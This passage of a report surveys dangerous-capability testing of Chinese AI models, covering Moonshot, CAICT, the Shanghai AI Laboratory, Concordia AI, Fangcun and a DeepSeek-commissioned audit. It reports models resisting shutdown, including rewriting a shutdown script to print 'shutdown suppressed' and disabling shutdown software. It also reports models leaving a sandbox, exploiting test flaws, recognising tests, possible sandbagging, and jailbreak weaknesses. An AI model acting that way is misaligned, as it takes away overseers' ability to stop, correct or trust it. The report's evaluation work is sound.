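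Many attackers wouldn't bother. The two versions are so close that someone who wanted a hacking assistant could use the released one, or download DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which scored slightly higher.

### The "absolute frontier" and the case for defenders

Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", AsiaOne reported at the launch. According to Maier, it also said that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been on sale for at least three months. This is a release principle of a sort, which is more than most Chinese developers had offered by then. It compares the model with other models, as DeepSeek's later rules for releasing weights also do, and sets no fixed limit.

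Comparing a new model with existing ones makes some sense, because one more model adds little to the danger if attackers can already get something equally good. For an open release, the more relevant comparison is with the best model that anyone can already download. Moonshot instead compared K3.1 Pro with closed models, whose owners can filter requests and ban users, so attackers may not be able to use those models' full hacking ability.

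The best open model on xdev-bench-hard was apparently V4.1-Flash, which solved 18 problems. The unfiltered K3.1 Pro would have beaten it by one problem, and the released version fell one short. The removal may therefore have kept Moonshot from setting a new record for open models, which would be consistent with its promise. But a gap of one problem is far too small to be sure of the ranking.

The standard also gets looser over time. Each time a new closed model raises the frontier, an open developer that stays a few months behind can release a model it would previously have held back, even if the world's software is no better protected. Moonshot responds that hacking ability should spread gradually so that defenders have time to adjust, and that open weights help them adjust because more organisations can check their own code, including old systems that rarely get a proper security review.

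*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) offers some support for the view that open release has been tolerable so far. Lambert had argued that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was about as capable as Claude Mythos, whose hacking ability had alarmed people in April, and that more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, there was little public evidence that much had changed. He also described an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from anyone who visited it in the Firefox browser. The exploit was only one of several steps in an attack, since an attacker would still have to lure people to the site.

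Lambert published this at the end of what some people were calling "Black October", a month with many newly disclosed critical flaws and several reported hacks. He largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it, and wrote that he was not a cyber expert. A quiet month or two is limited evidence, because victims often discover a break-in long after it happens. The many disclosures also don't show that open models were to blame, because defenders were using AI to look for flaws too.

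Moonshot's case for defenders is in tension with its data removal. A company auditing its old mail server needs a model that is good at finding flaws, and the removal may have weakened that skill along with the ability to attack. To find out, Moonshot would need separate scores for finding flaws and exploiting them, such as those from CyberGym and ExploitGym. xdev-bench-hard has only one score, which measures attacking.

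A week before the launch, the Chinese government proposed export controls on AI tools for making malware and finding vulnerabilities. The proposal is unlikely to be the main reason for the reported cut in hacking ability, because Moonshot had to train two versions of a very large model for its comparison and could hardly have done that in a week. However, Moonshot may have known the proposal was coming.

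### Biological and chemical risks

Moonshot's known disclosures about dangerous capabilities in K3.1 Pro all concern hacking. Coverage of the launch by Maier, Antipov, Constantin and AsiaOne mentions no test of whether the model could help with biological or chemical weapons, and no removal of data on those subjects. The K3 model card has no such test either, and the British and American testers looked only at hacking.

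The K3 card does include a score of 93.5% on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond. DeepSeek's R1 had scored 71.5%, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94.1%. As with R1, the score doesn't measure how much practical help the model could give in a laboratory, but it is level with the scores of American models whose developers consider weapons tests necessary.

An outside audit partly filled the gap. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) included questions on dual-use knowledge alongside tests of honesty, jailbreaks and misalignment. It compared K3 on Moonshot's own service, where reasoning and the provider's filter were on, to a copy of the weights hosted by another company, where both were off. This helps show how much the set-up matters, but not whether the filter or the reasoning caused any difference in the answers.

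Moonshot's findings on hacking are a good argument for testing its models' abilities in biology too. By testing for hacking, the company found that this dangerous ability was growing as a by-product of general training. It also reports that the same training brought gains in every domain. If those gains included planning experiments or working out why a laboratory procedure had failed, a hacking test would not have detected them.

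## Dangerous capability tests by Chinese institutions

In 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, tested DeepSeek and Qwen models for biological and chemical risks. DeepSeek's own reports on R1, V4 and V4.1-Flash contain no such tests. A laboratory can test a model without the developer's consent. It can download a model with public weights, ask it to diagnose a failed virus experiment, for example, and publish the score. If the weights are private, the laboratory can usually buy access through the API, though the developer's filters may then affect the result.

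Four Chinese institutions have published results relevant to dangerous capabilities, but some reveal much more about each model than others.

| Institution | What it tests | Does it name the models? | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAICT | Mainly coding safety, false statements and resistance to attacks | Mostly not | Summary ratings and selected results |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Seven areas of severe risk, including hacking, weapons and self-replication | Yes | Long technical reports |
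| Concordia AI | Hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control | Yes, often by model family | A risk index and periodic reports |
| Fangcun AI | The behaviour of AI agents | Yes | A report on DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash |

*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents another set of frontier risk tests, led by the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance.

### CAICT's unnamed models

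CAICT, which drafted the AIIA's safety commitments, launched its safety benchmark in April 2024 and relies on the AIIA to bring in companies. Jeff Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, compared three Chinese safety evaluations in 2025 and found that CAICT's clearly stood out for its regular updates. He recalls this comparison in *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of his ChinAI newsletter.

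The subject of the tests has changed several times. The first batch, in 2024, covered adversarial attacks such as prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions into text that the model reads. The benchmark also included topics such as "appeal for power", which are closer to loss of human control. But the May 2025 update reported only on hallucinations, false statements that models present as fact, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

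In July 2025, CAICT published an evaluation of 15 models that write code: nine Qwen models from Alibaba, four GLM models from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated one model as a controllable risk, three as low risk, nine as medium and two as high. CAICT also published the two high-risk models' results on individual tests. However, ChinAI points out that CAICT has anonymised most of the results it reports.

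CAICT's ratings are anonymous, so a hospital that wants to use one of the two DeepSeek models can't use them to choose between the two. Both high-risk ratings might belong to DeepSeek or both to Alibaba, and the single model rated controllable could have come from any of the three companies. The results do show that risky coding models are common, which is a good reason for the hospital to test whichever model it picks. Other researchers can't check an anonymous rating by repeating the tests on the same model, and a developer with a bad rating loses no customers over it. CAICT may accept these drawbacks in return for cooperation, since few companies would volunteer for a public rating of "high risk".

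The ratings may also have little to do with capability. CAICT calls this category of test "coding LLM safety/security capabilities", which suggests that it rates how safely a model handles code rather than how well it can attack. A model that is bad at hacking could then be rated "high risk" because it doesn't refuse harmful requests.

CAICT summarised several of its tests in a November 2025 report that named DeepSeek's R1. CAICT and the payments company Ant Group had found that 6% of R1's reasoning processes involved sensitive categories, a content safety result that CAICT called a "new type of content security risk". CAICT also wrote that attacks had caused a 200% surge in harmful output from a Chinese reasoning model, which it did not name. If this means the rate tripled, it could have risen from 1% to 3% or from 30% to 90%, which would pose very different risks to the public.

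CAICT invited companies to register for its first tests of 2026, which it planned to run in June and July, and promised to issue certificates and publish the results. The programme again included coding models, as well as smartphones, development platforms and agents that automate security work. Ding was especially interested in a test of "AI coding autonomy rate", which might show how much programming a model can do by itself. None of the tests he picked out concerns biological or chemical weapons. Certificates would at least link results to named products. But a company that expects a bad result need not register, so customers couldn't tell whether a model without a certificate had failed the test or never taken it.

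### The Shanghai framework's yellow and red lines

The Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests are much closer to those in Western system cards. In July 2025, the lab published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, written with Concordia AI. It then applied the framework to 18 named models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025).

The framework has two kinds of threshold. A red line marks an outcome that nobody should tolerate. A yellow line is an early warning, based on a concrete scenario that could contribute to such an outcome. The lines divide models into three zones. A developer can deploy a green-zone model as usual and keep monitoring it, while a yellow-zone model needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. The developer of a red-zone model should suspend development or deployment until it has reduced the risk enough.

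The laboratory works out how a model could cause harm by considering the deployment environment, the threat source and the enabling capability together. For example, the enabling capability could be working out why a virus culture keeps dying, and the threat source could be a small group that wants a weapon but has little laboratory experience. The environment could be a hosted service that checks its customers' identities or a file that anyone can download. The model's test score is the same in both environments, but the group would find it much easier to get help from the downloadable model.

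Version 2.0 of the framework has red lines for cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. Its main tools for managing yellow-zone models are identity checks on users, limits on API inputs and outputs, and oversight of how customers deploy the model, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). These tools do not work on downloaded weights.

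Tse and colleagues published their own framework in November 2026 to fill that gap. Five of the eight contributors work at Concordia AI and three at Zhipu. They argue that an open-weight model should count as crossing a line at a lower level of capability than a hosted model, and that developers should judge it by what a well-resourced attacker could get from it through fine-tuning. Under the framework, a developer stages or restricts the release of a yellow-zone model and suspends or postpones the release of a red-zone model. Tse and colleagues also warn that small increases in risk can add up over many releases if developers compare each new model only with existing ones, as Moonshot did for Kimi K3.1 Pro. They recommend that developers periodically review whether the threshold for release needs to change.

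This is the closest thing to a frontier safety framework that Zhipu is known to have put its name to since the Seoul deadline of February 2025. But it is written as advice to developers in general, and helping to write it does not commit Zhipu to following it. The contributors cite GLM-5.3 as an example of staged access, which they recommend for yellow-zone models. If Zhipu had published GLM-5.3's zone and the scores that placed it there, outsiders could have judged whether a two-week delay was enough.

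### What the laboratory found

The July 2025 tests covered 18 models, including two from DeepSeek and six from Alibaba. The other ten came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral. No model crossed a red line.

| Risk area | Result in July 2025 | Updated in February 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | All models in the green zone | Yes |
| Biological and chemical risks | Yellow zone not ruled out for most models | No |
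| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models in the yellow zone | Yes |
| Deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | Yes |
| Uncontrolled AI research | All models in the green zone | Yes |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | Yes |
| Collusion between agents | No zone given | No |

For biology, the laboratory tested whether models could find errors in lab procedures, what they knew about hazardous biology, and whether they refused to share it. It ran a similar test of hazardous knowledge in chemistry. It could not rule out the yellow zone for most models, and said that stronger claims would need detailed threat modelling and more in-depth assessment. This is weaker than a finding that the models were dangerous, but it told users more than DeepSeek had.

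Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated the tests in February in version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. They tested 13 models, eight of them Chinese: two each from Alibaba and ByteDance, and one each from Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and Tencent. This time they did not include DeepSeek. To test hacking, they used capture-the-flag challenges and PACEbench, a benchmark they expanded to 32 simulated environments in which a model has to carry out an attack by itself. The models quickly solved easy and medium capture-the-flag challenges but consistently failed those that required long planning or complex reverse engineering (working out how a finished program operates without its source code). They often succeeded on the first try but rarely recovered from a mistake.

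By July, Kimi K3 had passed that ceiling by completing a whole simulated network attack in the British and American tests. The tests differ, so the results don't measure how much Chinese models improved between February and July, but a user relying on the February findings would have underestimated what the newest open models could do.

Liu and colleagues also found that a model became dishonest on unrelated subjects when only 1% to 5% of its training examples were flawed. This matters for open-weight models because many people retrain them. A company could download a model that had passed an honesty test, fine-tune it on its own slightly faulty data, and unintentionally make it less honest.

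The February update left out biology and chemistry. Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax, Tencent and ByteDance had no models in the July 2025 tests, so the laboratory's two reports contain no biology results for them. Biology is also the area where the developers have published least.

The laboratory's methods have much in common with Western ones. Elmgren and colleagues reported that it had used Inspect, the testing software of the UK's AI Security Institute, and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw Chinese and Western testers converging on the same risks and methods. Elmgren and colleagues still considered Chinese risk evaluation far less developed than the American and British work. According to AI45Lab's project page, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, the laboratory has released a toolkit that developers could build on, with more than 25 safety datasets, including benchmarks from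 its own tests.

The laboratory's influence may grow through official standards. Its director, Zhou Bowen, chairs a new national standards group on AI safety, and a CAICT official is one of the vice-chairs, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. At the group's first meeting, on 31 March 2026, Zhou called for it to anticipate frontier risks and explore ways for countries to recognise one another's evaluation results.

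### Concordia AI's risk index

The consultancy Concordia AI tracks models over time through its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. It introduced the platform with a report on the third quarter of 2025 and summarised the findings in *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*. The platform covers 15 developers from China and elsewhere, and four risk areas: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control.

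In each area, a model receives a capability score and a safety score. The capability score reflects tests such as capture-the-flag challenges or finding errors in laboratory procedures. The safety score reflects tests such as refusing harmful requests, resisting jailbreaks and answering honestly. A risk index combines the two scores, rising with capability and falling with safety. The summary doesn't give the formula, though the weighting greatly affects the result for a model that is both very capable and very well guarded.

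Over the year to the third quarter of 2025, the highest index that any model had reached rose by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. The trends differed between developers:

- OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families had consistently low indices in all four areas.
- DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models had early peaks in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, and then declined.
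- Tencent's Hunyuan models became steeply riskier in biology.
- xAI's Grok models showed a sharp rise in loss-of-control risk.

The differences therefore don't split neatly between Chinese and Western companies. Safeguards were weak at many companies. Only 15% of the models refused more than 80% of one set of harmful biology requests, and 35% refused less than 20%. Concordia AI also tested 31 jailbreak methods, and only the GPT and Claude families consistently scored above 80 out of 100 for resisting them.

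The models were already highly capable in biology. Four of them, including OpenAI's o4-mini, did better than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. Open-weight models scored notably lower in biology than proprietary ones, but the two groups were about equally capable and safe in the other areas.

The index can understate the risk from open-weight models. A model that is excellent at hacking but refuses almost every harmful request could have the same index as one that is bad at hacking and refuses nothing. If both have open weights, an attacker can remove the first model's refusals by fine-tuning it, making it far more dangerous than the second. For such models, the capability score alone is a better guide to the worst case. The fall in DeepSeek's and Qwen's indices is reassuring about ordinary use, but if it came from better refusals, it is much less reassuring about determined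 attackers.

Results were more mixed by 2026. In May, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. It launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July, and in August it announced that risk indices had risen severalfold and multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Changes to the tests in the new version could explain some of that increase, but probably not all of it, because Chinese developers themselves reported a sharp rise in hacking scores that summer.

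### Fangcun's tests of DeepSeek

Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, published 34 evaluations in October 2026 of the version of V4.1-Flash that DeepSeek released on 17 October. They tested whether an agent running on the model would exceed its instructions, evade human oversight or improperly influence people, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). These tests mainly measure propensity. DeepSeek had described propensity problems during training but had not published a propensity test of the finished model.

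The new version did better than earlier V4 models in several tests, including scenarios that involved blackmail or access to potentially dangerous tools. But it still disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests when warned that it was about to be shut down. That rate fell to 2% when testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. In another test, which involved a long-running task, it stopped a different agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere.

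Fangcun's researchers attribute this to the model's drive to finish its work. The drop from 39% to 2% fits that explanation better than a fixed aim of staying switched on, which would give the model less reason to give way when told. The drop also suggests that companies running agents on the model could easily reduce the problem by stating in the instructions that shutdown is allowed, but a company that didn't know about the problem would have no reason to do so.

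The 39% figure may not reflect the model's behaviour in ordinary use, because Fangcun found that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. The tests were independent, as Fangcun received no funding, free computing or private access from DeepSeek. However, Fangcun used only the public API. DeepSeek's weights were also public, and with a downloaded copy the group could have examined the model's internal states or tested it after retraining.

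### What only the developer can supply

Outside testers of an open-weight model can do much of what its developer would do before release. They can choose the tests, compare rival models under the same conditions, remove a model's refusals and retrain it to do harm. This takes money and skill, and the largest models are expensive to run, let alone retrain. Tse and colleagues explain that grading a model's responses to test inputs only sets a lower limit on the harm it could do, and that tampering with the model gives a better idea of the upper limit. For a closed model such as Qwen4-Max, outsiders depend on the access Alibaba offers.

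Outside testers can't determine what data a model was trained on, even with full access to its weights. A tester who found that Tencent's Hy4 was bad at building exploits would not be able to tell whether the limits on its training data were the cause. Only Moonshot could compare Kimi K3.1 Pro with the version trained on the security data, because nobody else had that version.

Outside testers also cannot explain why a developer released a model. The Shanghai AI Laboratory can put a model in the yellow zone, but the zone reflects the laboratory's own judgement. Its tests do not show whether the developer ran similar ones, what result would have stopped the release, or who made the decision. Outside tests would be more useful if developers published their own thresholds, because testers could then check whether a model fell below them.

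The testers also vary in their independence. Concordia AI rates DeepSeek's models on its platform, and DeepSeek paid it for a separate assessment, *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). Concordia AI also wrote the open-weight framework with Zhipu, another company whose models it has good reason to monitor. There is no sign that these relationships have affected its ratings, and some overlap is hard to avoid in a field with so few specialists. But readers would have more confidence in the index if another group could reproduce it from a published formula and scores.

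Timing limits all of these tests. The Shanghai laboratory stopped adding models to its February 2026 report on 31 January, so its Zhipu results are for GLM-4.7, although Zhipu released GLM-5 early that year. Fangcun published within two weeks of DeepSeek's release, but by then the model had processed about 33.6 trillion tokens in a single week on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models. A developer can test its model before anyone else has a copy, but outsiders can do so only if the developer gives them early access or, as with Kimi K3, opens a hosted version before releasing the weights.

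## The outside assessment that DeepSeek commissioned

On 25 November 2026, Concordia AI published an assessment, paid for by DeepSeek, of V4-Pro-0813, the August version of DeepSeek's V4-Pro. DeepSeek is not known to have published or commissioned any earlier test of whether one of its models could help with biological or chemical weapons. Concordia AI found that the model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open-weight and proprietary models in all five areas it tested, but that its safeguards held up poorly against determined attackers. In 40% of the relevant cases, the model without guardrails also rewrote the script that should have shut it down.

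### The terms

The two organisations agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the results. Concordia AI designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results, and DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings. DeepSeek had agreed to those terms, according to *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026), which draws on a South China Morning Post report. The agreement matters because, without one, a company might leave a mild report alone but interfere with a harsher one. DeepSeek did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment, so this account of the terms comes from Concordia AI alone.

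### How Concordia AI tested the model

The assessment is 84 pages long and covers 36 evaluations, according to Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (Souissi, 2026). Sixteen measure what the model can do, 13 measure how it tends to behave, and seven measure how well it resists attacks on its safeguards.

DeepSeek's own reports had never combined these kinds of test for one model. A bank deciding whether to give its staff V4-Pro needs to know both how much harm the model can do and how hard it is to make the model do that harm.

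The five areas are hacking, biology, chemistry, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They closely match the systemic risks in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) uses to grade developers. The main difference is that the code also covers radiological and nuclear weapons.

Concordia AI compared V4-Pro-0813 with the April version of V4-Pro, two open-weight models (GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison with the April version shows whether DeepSeek's model had become safer, and the other comparisons show how much V4-Pro-0813 adds to what people can already get from other models. The assessment does not include DeepSeek's newer V4.1-Flash, released in September.

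The testers also ran the model with and without guardrails. The runs with guardrails are a guide to what happens when people use a hosted service that has them, while the runs without are closer to what happens when a company downloads the weights and adds no filter of its own.

Concordia AI then checked for problems that could have distorted the scores. One was contamination, where a model's training data includes test questions. For example, if a question about a failed cell culture had appeared online with its answer, the model might reproduce the answer without being able to diagnose a new failure. The testers also audited the test logs for refusals, which can make a model seem less capable than it is, and for shortcuts, which can have the opposite effect.

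The outside assessors found that V4-Pro-0813 had some tendency to search for answers directly or to exploit flaws in the test environment. It took few such shortcuts, so its scores are probably not badly inflated. But DeepSeek had seen V4.1-Flash do similar things, and Kimi K3 had left its sandbox to look up answers, so this behavior seems fairly common among recent Chinese models.

### Dangerous capabilities

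| Risk area | Main finding | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Helps people find and exploit software flaws | No complete attack on a live target by itself |
| Biology | Outperforms human baselines on some benchmarks | Not shown to help with every stage of making a weapon |
| Chemistry | Has substantial knowledge | Behind the strongest models on advanced reasoning and hazardous compounds |
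| Manipulation | Covert attempts are easier to spot than the April version's | Less inclined than other models to avoid persuasion on harmful topics |
| Loss of control | Limited ability to copy or improve itself, or to act covertly for long | Often resists shutdown when unguarded |

The hacking result fits DeepSeek's published scores for V4-Pro, which solved 5.4% of ExploitGym tasks, compared with 15.0% for GLM-5.3. Concordia AI wrote that V4-Pro-0813 "cannot" carry out a complete attack on a live target autonomously. Le Monde Informatique reported more cautiously that the tests did not demonstrate this ability. The cautious wording is better because a failed test is weak evidence that a model will always fail. Kimi K3, for instance, completed a simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. At that rate, testers who made only four attempts would see only failures about two times in three.

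V4-Pro-0813 had the most trouble with attacks that required many steps over a long period. That limits what it can do alone, but a human attacker could plan the operation and use the model for individual steps, such as turning a known flaw into a working exploit. Concordia AI found that the model makes exploiting flaws easier for such attackers.

The model scored higher than the human baselines on selected biology benchmarks. Concordia AI concluded that the model may reduce the knowledge needed for certain dual-use tasks, including troubleshooting failed laboratory experiments and interpreting DNA and protein sequences. An attacker would also need materials, equipment and manual skill, and the results do not show that the model could help with the whole process of developing a weapon. The results would be much more worrying if the baselines came from specialists rather than students.

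The manipulation results are harder to interpret. V4-Pro-0813's covert attempts to manipulate people were easier to spot than its predecessor's, and Concordia AI counted this as a fall in capability. But safety training might have the same effect by making a model try less hard to manipulate people, without reducing its underlying ability. Someone could then retrain the model to use that ability. V4-Pro-0813 was also much more likely than its predecessor to avoid persuasion on harmful topics, though it still did clearly worse on this than the other models.

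Ranking below the best models does not show that a model is safe. CAISI, which ran the April version of V4, estimated that leading American models tend to be about eight months ahead of leading Chinese ones. OpenAI released GPT-5 about eight months before V4 and treated it as "High" capability in biology and chemistry. General ability is only a rough guide to ability in biology, but a model eight months behind the frontier could still be above a threshold that an American developer takes seriously.

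DeepSeek had published no threshold to compare the results with. Its policy on systemic risks, which covers the same areas, came out about a week after the assessment (每日经济新闻, *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策*, 2026).

### Jailbreaks and guardrails

Overall, V4-Pro-0813 was substantially safer than the April version. But under adaptive attacks, in which attackers adjust their approach as the model responds, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the risk area. Guardrails raised its robustness to attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology.

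Readers can't find the net loss in each area by subtracting one range from the other, because the area with the largest fall may not be the one with the smallest gain. Guardrails could have made up for the whole loss in some area, but at worst an area that lost 65 points could have regained only 18.2, leaving it about 47 points below its score in ordinary use.

DeepSeek's filter had looked much stronger in the company's own tests of R1, where it cut the rate of unsafe answers to jailbreak prompts by nearly 82 percentage points. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, since the models, guardrails and scoring may all differ, but the difference in attacks probably matters most. DeepSeek combined its questions with a fixed set of jailbreak templates, whereas Concordia AI's attacks adapted to the model. A filter that stops nearly all of a fixed list can still fail against someone who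 keeps trying, so developers who report only fixed attacks are likely to overstate their protection.

With guardrails on, V4-Pro-0813 was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models, but it broke safety rules much more often without them. A company that runs the model on its own servers to keep its data private, such as a hospital with patient records, loses any filter that DeepSeek runs and has to supply its own.

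Other testers, whom DeepSeek is not known to have paid, also found its safeguards weak. FAR.AI, an American research group, had earlier called V4-Pro's built-in safeguards brittle across high-risk areas, according to Stan. Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory that evaluates AI safety, found that V4-Pro was vulnerable to a widely known, three-year-old jailbreak. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 resisted the same jailbreak, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*.

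*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* also suggests that this problem has more to do with DeepSeek than with Chinese developers in general. DeepSeek came eighth of nine developers for overall safety, with 31.6 points out of 100. Zhipu (59.3) and Alibaba (48.3) both scored higher than the American company Meta (33.9), and France's Mistral came last with 17.9. The scores are for developers rather than particular model versions, so they can't confirm the improvement that Concordia AI found between April and August.

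### The shutdown tests

*DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) describes the assessment's shutdown tests. The testers gave the model a job in a computing environment that contained a script for switching the model off once the job was done. In one run, the model rewrote the script to print "shutdown suppressed" and carried on working. It interfered in this way in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them.

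It isn't obvious why guardrails should help here. A filter that looks for harmful text would find little to block in a small change to a script. Perhaps the guardrails interrupted some of the runs or gave the model extra instructions. The reason matters to a company that runs the model itself, because it could easily copy an extra instruction but might find a monitoring system harder to copy.

Fangcun AI had found similar behaviour a month earlier. In 39% of its tests, V4.1-Flash disabled shutdown software after a warning. The 39% and 40% rates are probably close by coincidence, since the models and tests were different. But two groups have now found the same behaviour in two DeepSeek models, so a fault in one group's test is a less likely explanation.

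To escape human control, a model would have to do much more than edit a script, such as copy itself elsewhere or hide what it was doing. Concordia AI found that V4-Pro-0813 had limited ability to do either. For now, an engineer could stop such a model by cutting off its access to the computer it runs on. The results for V4.1-Flash are a little less comforting, because AsiaOne reported that Fangcun found it could exploit gaps in monitoring and follow deceptive instructions during long tasks.

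### Evaluation awareness

Concordia AI found frequent evaluation awareness on two benchmarks, Shutdown-Resistance and Agentic-Misalignment, and advised caution in interpreting the results. Anthropic uses "agentic misalignment" to mean that a model pursues its own motivation against a user's instructions, for example by protecting another model or steering a human coworker. It distinguishes this from harmful compliance, in which the model does something harmful at the user's request.

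According to Faisal, the model showed signs of knowing it was in a test in 80% of the unguarded shutdown runs. If that figure and the published resistance rate cover the same runs, the model showed these signs in at least half of the cases where it resisted. In the other 20% of runs, the published rates are consistent with it resisting every time or not at all. A separate resistance rate for those runs would be useful because they are the most informative about ordinary use.

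A model's awareness that it is being tested could bias the results in either direction. It may behave better than usual, so it would resist shutdown more often in real work than in the test. Or it may treat the scenario as a story or puzzle in which it is supposed to outwit the shutdown script, so the test would exaggerate the danger. Faisal reports that Concordia AI treated the behaviour as an early warning and cautioned against reading it as a sign of intent, which seems right.

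In 2026, Neo Research used a version of Anthropic's misalignment test, which puts models in fictional scenarios that threaten their goals or their continued operation. It measured how often each model recognised the test and adjusted its answers.

| Model | Evaluation awareness (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nearly 80 |
| Moonshot Kimi K2.6 | 60 |
| Zhipu GLM-5.1 | 39 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 17 |

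Neo Research read V4-Pro's written reasoning and found that the model did recognise that it was in a fictional scenario designed to test it, but didn't act on this consistently. The researchers attributed the inconsistency to weaker reasoning, so DeepSeek's low figure is not much of an achievement. This suggests that models' awareness of being tested will become a bigger problem as DeepSeek's models improve.

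Neo Research's 17% and the 80% from Concordia AI's shutdown runs measure different things. Neo Research looked for cases where the model recognised the test and changed its answers, whereas the 80% counts any sign of recognition. The scenarios also differed, and Neo Research appears to have tested the April version. The figures therefore can't show whether DeepSeek's August update made the model more aware of being tested.

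Western models also recognise when they are being tested, since Claude scored highest. Clement Neo, a co-founder of Neo Research, told the South China Morning Post that Western laboratories such as Anthropic have invested heavily in research on this kind of risk, while Chinese ones have concentrated on capability benchmarks. If he is right, that research has not stopped Claude from recognising tests, though it may help Anthropic notice when this happens and discount the results.

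Awareness is mainly a problem for tests of propensity, but it can also affect capability tests. The Next Web points out that researchers have documented leading Western models sandbagging, or deliberately hiding what they can do. Concordia AI's log audits would catch a model that openly refused a hacking task, but would be less likely to catch one that deliberately wrote an exploit that didn't work.

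### Payment and access

If a developer drops a testing company after a harsh report, the testing company may soften its next report for another client, even if nobody asks it to. A fixed fee does not remove this pressure, nor does giving up the veto. Concordia AI also offers consulting and works with other Chinese developers, so it has some reason to care what they think of it.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends several protections against this. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships and use standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. People would have to wait before moving between audit work and the industry. The paper also recommends research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Concordia AI disclosed that DeepSeek paid it a fixed fee, but the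 other protections need rules for the whole field, which one testing company can't create.

Brundage and colleagues propose giving a company a structured opportunity to correct factual errors, as long as it can't influence the conclusions. Concordia AI's terms were stricter on this point, and DeepSeek did not review the findings at all. That made interference less likely, but it also removed a chance to catch mistakes, such as a wrong setting that made the model perform badly.

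The findings are some evidence that the assessment was independent, because several reflect badly on DeepSeek, including the 40% figure and the collapse in safety scores under attack. Other findings are useful to DeepSeek, especially that its model had become much safer and that its guarded version compared well with open-weight rivals. Outside results from Fangcun, FAR.AI and Neo Research support the unfavorable findings but do less to confirm the favorable ones, apart from Fangcun's work on a different model.

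Concordia AI's expertise is easier to establish. In 2026 the European AI Office chose it as one of 20 organisations to attend a workshop on what the EU should require of outside evaluators, and the selection criteria included experience of evaluating general-purpose models. The invitation did not accredit Concordia AI, though. Brundage and colleagues call for a formal accreditation programme and a body to oversee the auditors.

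The limits on access may matter more than the payment. Concordia AI did black-box testing through an API, so it could not inspect the model's internal workings or retrain it. Testers of closed models often have no alternative, but DeepSeek publishes its weights. CAISI had already run the April version itself, with up to a million weighted tokens for each hacking challenge.

Retraining would have been particularly useful, because neither the guarded nor the unguarded runs cover a version that an attacker has fine-tuned. By the standard that Concordia AI's own staff set in their open-weight framework, the capability results therefore give only a lower limit on the danger. The assessment may have left out retraining because it is expensive for a model as large as V4-Pro.

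Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits and say that the best current audits reach only the lowest. At that level, auditors can mainly report on the properties of a particular system, which is roughly what Concordia AI did. The next level requires auditors to see more non-public information and examine the company as a whole. For DeepSeek, that might mean examining how it filters its training data, who can stop a release, and whether it uses stronger models internally.

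### A report fifteen weeks after the release

DeepSeek released V4-Pro-0813 on 13 August, almost 15 weeks before the assessment came out. In the meantime, companies downloaded the weights without knowing how the model behaved under attack. DeepSeek also could not use the published findings to decide whether to release the model.

The findings were also becoming outdated. By late November, DeepSeek had released V4.1-Flash and updated it. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4.1-Flash solved nearly three times as many ExploitGym tasks as V4-Pro, so the finding that V4-Pro-0813 trailed the best open-weight models may not apply to V4.1-Flash. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and they recommend a fresh review after any major new release.

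Tencent's timing was better. According to Stan, it worked with two safety firms, Alice and Fangcun AI, to test Hy4 before release, so it could respond to a bad result while it still controlled the weights. DeepSeek could do the same with its next model. British and American government testers produced preliminary results on Kimi K3's hacking ability within a week of its hosted launch, but an assessment with 36 evaluations would take longer, so DeepSeek would probably have to give testers access before launch.

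## DeepSeek's rules for releasing model weights

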